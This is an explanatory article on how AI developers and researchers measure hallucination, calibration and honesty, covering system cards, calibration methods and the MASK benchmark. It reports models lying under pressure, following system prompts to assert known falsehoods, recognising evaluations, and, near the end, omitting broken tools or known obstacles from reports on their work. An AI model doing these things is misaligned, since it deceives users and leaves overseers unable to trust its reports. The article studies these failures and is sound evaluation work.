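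Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is higher than GPT-6 Astra's rate, but the rate can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. The newer model would make as many errors as GPT-6 Astra if it left about 14% fewer questions without a correct answer, and fewer errors if the difference was larger. Artificial Analysis may also have changed the test, since the November results come from version 1.1.

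Knowing many facts and declining to guess are different skills. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one.

### When a developer's report is good evidence

Results that make the developer's own model look bad deserve more trust, because the company has little reason to exaggerate them. For example, Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes a finding from OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of responses on PersonQA, an internal test, three times the rate of the older o1. In a 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 lowered its SimpleQA accuracy from 46% to 44% and raised its hallucination rate from 49% to 52%. With about 4,000 questions,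 the rise in hallucination rate is a little under three standard errors.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was slightly lower. Reporting correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately is more informative than reporting a single rate.

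Outsiders could check most of these figures if developers disclosed a little more. The most useful disclosure would be a random sample of the prompts with the model's answers and the grader's verdicts, because others could then grade the same answers. A developer that can't release users' conversations could still publish the number of prompts, how it selected them, the grader's instructions, and the counts of correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. It would also need to state whether the model could search and how much reasoning it did. OpenAI's announcement gives each model's best score at any level of effort, but customers may use a different level.

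Developers should also make corrections visible. When OpenAI found a mistake in Astra's health scores, it added a dated note to the system card, but the hallucination figure in the announcement changed without a note. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are normal but that companies should explain what changed in the test.

Even with all of this, a system card could show only that one release is more accurate than another. To learn how tuning affected accuracy, readers would need results from the same tests on the base model, with a few-shot prompt so that it attempts the questions.

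### Three ways to get a model's confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, its estimate that an answer it has already given is true, or what it writes when asked how sure it is. These can differ for the same answer, so a model might give "1912" a probability of 60%, rate it 80% likely to be true when shown it again, and write "I'm 95% sure".

The probability a model assigns to an answer comes directly from the calculations that produce its text, but it depends on wording as well as facts. For example, "the US" and "America" may split the probability of a single answer, so each wording looks less certain than the answer they share.

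In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had language models judge their own answers. They sampled an answer from a model, put it in a new prompt with the question, and asked the model whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as its estimate of the chance that the answer was correct. For large models, these estimates were fairly well calibrated on several kinds of questions, and they improved when the prompt also showed other answers the model had sampled. If those answers give five different dates for the same event, for example, there is good reason to doubt all of them.

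A model that checks its own answer draws on the same stored knowledge it used to produce it. If it learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably give that date every time and then judge it to be true. The method is therefore better at catching guesses than learned errors.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would answer it correctly. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them.

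Most of their models were not tuned to answer requests. When they tested one trained with RLHF, its probabilities were too extreme, but a simple adjustment largely fixed this. If a model gives option i a raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Raising the temperature T moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. At a temperature of 2.5, two options with probabilities of 95% and 5% become 76% and 24%. If this is enough to restore calibration, tuning has distorted the scale of the model's confidence but not the model's ability to distinguish answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

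In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI found a similar loss of calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. Expected calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after tuning. Huang, Li and colleagues found larger increases in open models that had to write their own answers. For one tuned model, discarding the less confident of its high-confidence answers barely helped. Adjusting the temperature may therefore be enough to correct calibration on multiple-choice questions but not on free answers.

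### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users usually see only the text of its replies. A model produces "I'm 95% sure" the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the process forces the number to match the probability of its answer. If the people who ranked replies during tuning preferred confident ones, the model may have learned to write high numbers.

Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess on each SimpleQA question and their confidence in it as a percentage. Models were right more often when they gave higher percentages, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but all overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. The two were close for OpenAI's o1-preview, whose consistency was a better guide to its accuracy than its stated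 confidence.

The results were worse in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions by Phan, Gatti and colleagues. The models answered few questions correctly but usually stated high confidence, and most had calibration errors above 70%. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which was bound to make a model's confidence look misplaced. Old models do badly on conversations selected for their errors for the same reason.

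Scores on this exam have since risen a lot, and OpenAI lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra when it can use tools. Higher accuracy would reduce the calibration error even if the models' stated confidence stayed the same. A model that always gives its confidence as 90% has a calibration error of 80 points when 10% of its answers are right, and 33 points when 57% are.

Admitting uncertainty is a simpler form of stated confidence, and recent models differ greatly in how often they do it. On ECLeKTic, which uses questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Claude Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, it was right on 73% of the questions it attempted. *Honesty & Hallucinations* calls this well calibrated, but establishing that would also require knowing how often the model would have been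 right on the questions it declined. If it could have answered most of those correctly, it was too cautious.

What a statement of confidence is worth depends on how often the model makes the same statement when it is wrong. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are correct, and that it writes "I'm sure" with 95% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An answer with "I'm sure" is then correct with probability

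(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 72%,

hardly more than the 70% for any answer. If the model instead wrote it with 60% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, the probability would be 93%. The only way to find out which kind of model one has is to try it on similar questions with known answers. After that, its confidence can help decide which answers a person should check. Without such a test, a confident tone is weak evidence.

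### A confident model can be wrong, and a knowledgeable one can lie

Calibration measures how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is separate from honesty. A model that learned a false date and states it with 99% confidence is overconfident but not dishonest.

The MASK benchmark scores honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when asked neutrally. Evasive replies don't count as lies. Ren and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that no model was openly truthful under pressure in more than half of the cases.

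A model can become slightly more accurate and still tell more lies, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model knows the truth about 90 of 100 propositions and, under pressure to state the opposite, lies about 40% of those 90. It tells 36 lies and makes perhaps 10 more false statements about propositions it was wrong about anyway, for a total of 46. If further training raises its knowledge to 95 propositions and its tendency to lie stays the same, it makes 43 false statements, but 38 of them are lies.

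Developers now include MASK in their own reports. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers it in a separate section from factual hallucinations and false premises. More recently, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Its net score on factual questions was almost unchanged from Mythos 5, so an accuracy test alone would not have shown this.

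Some of these cases may not be dishonest. A model that writes a misleading press release on request could be compared to an actor reading a script, and it doesn't deceive the person who gave the instruction, though it may deceive people who read the release. The neutral answers are also only a stand-in for belief, since the wording of the questions may lead a model to give the same answer every time.

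Models may also behave better in tests than in use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reports GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model lies less when it suspects a test, its honesty score will be too high.

Self-reports are easiest to check when they concern the model's own actions, because software can log actions such as web searches. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Its answer might still have been correct, but a user would have been wrong to think it was based on a search. OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A fact that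 a model recalls from its training has to be checked against an outside source, because there is no comparable log to check it against.
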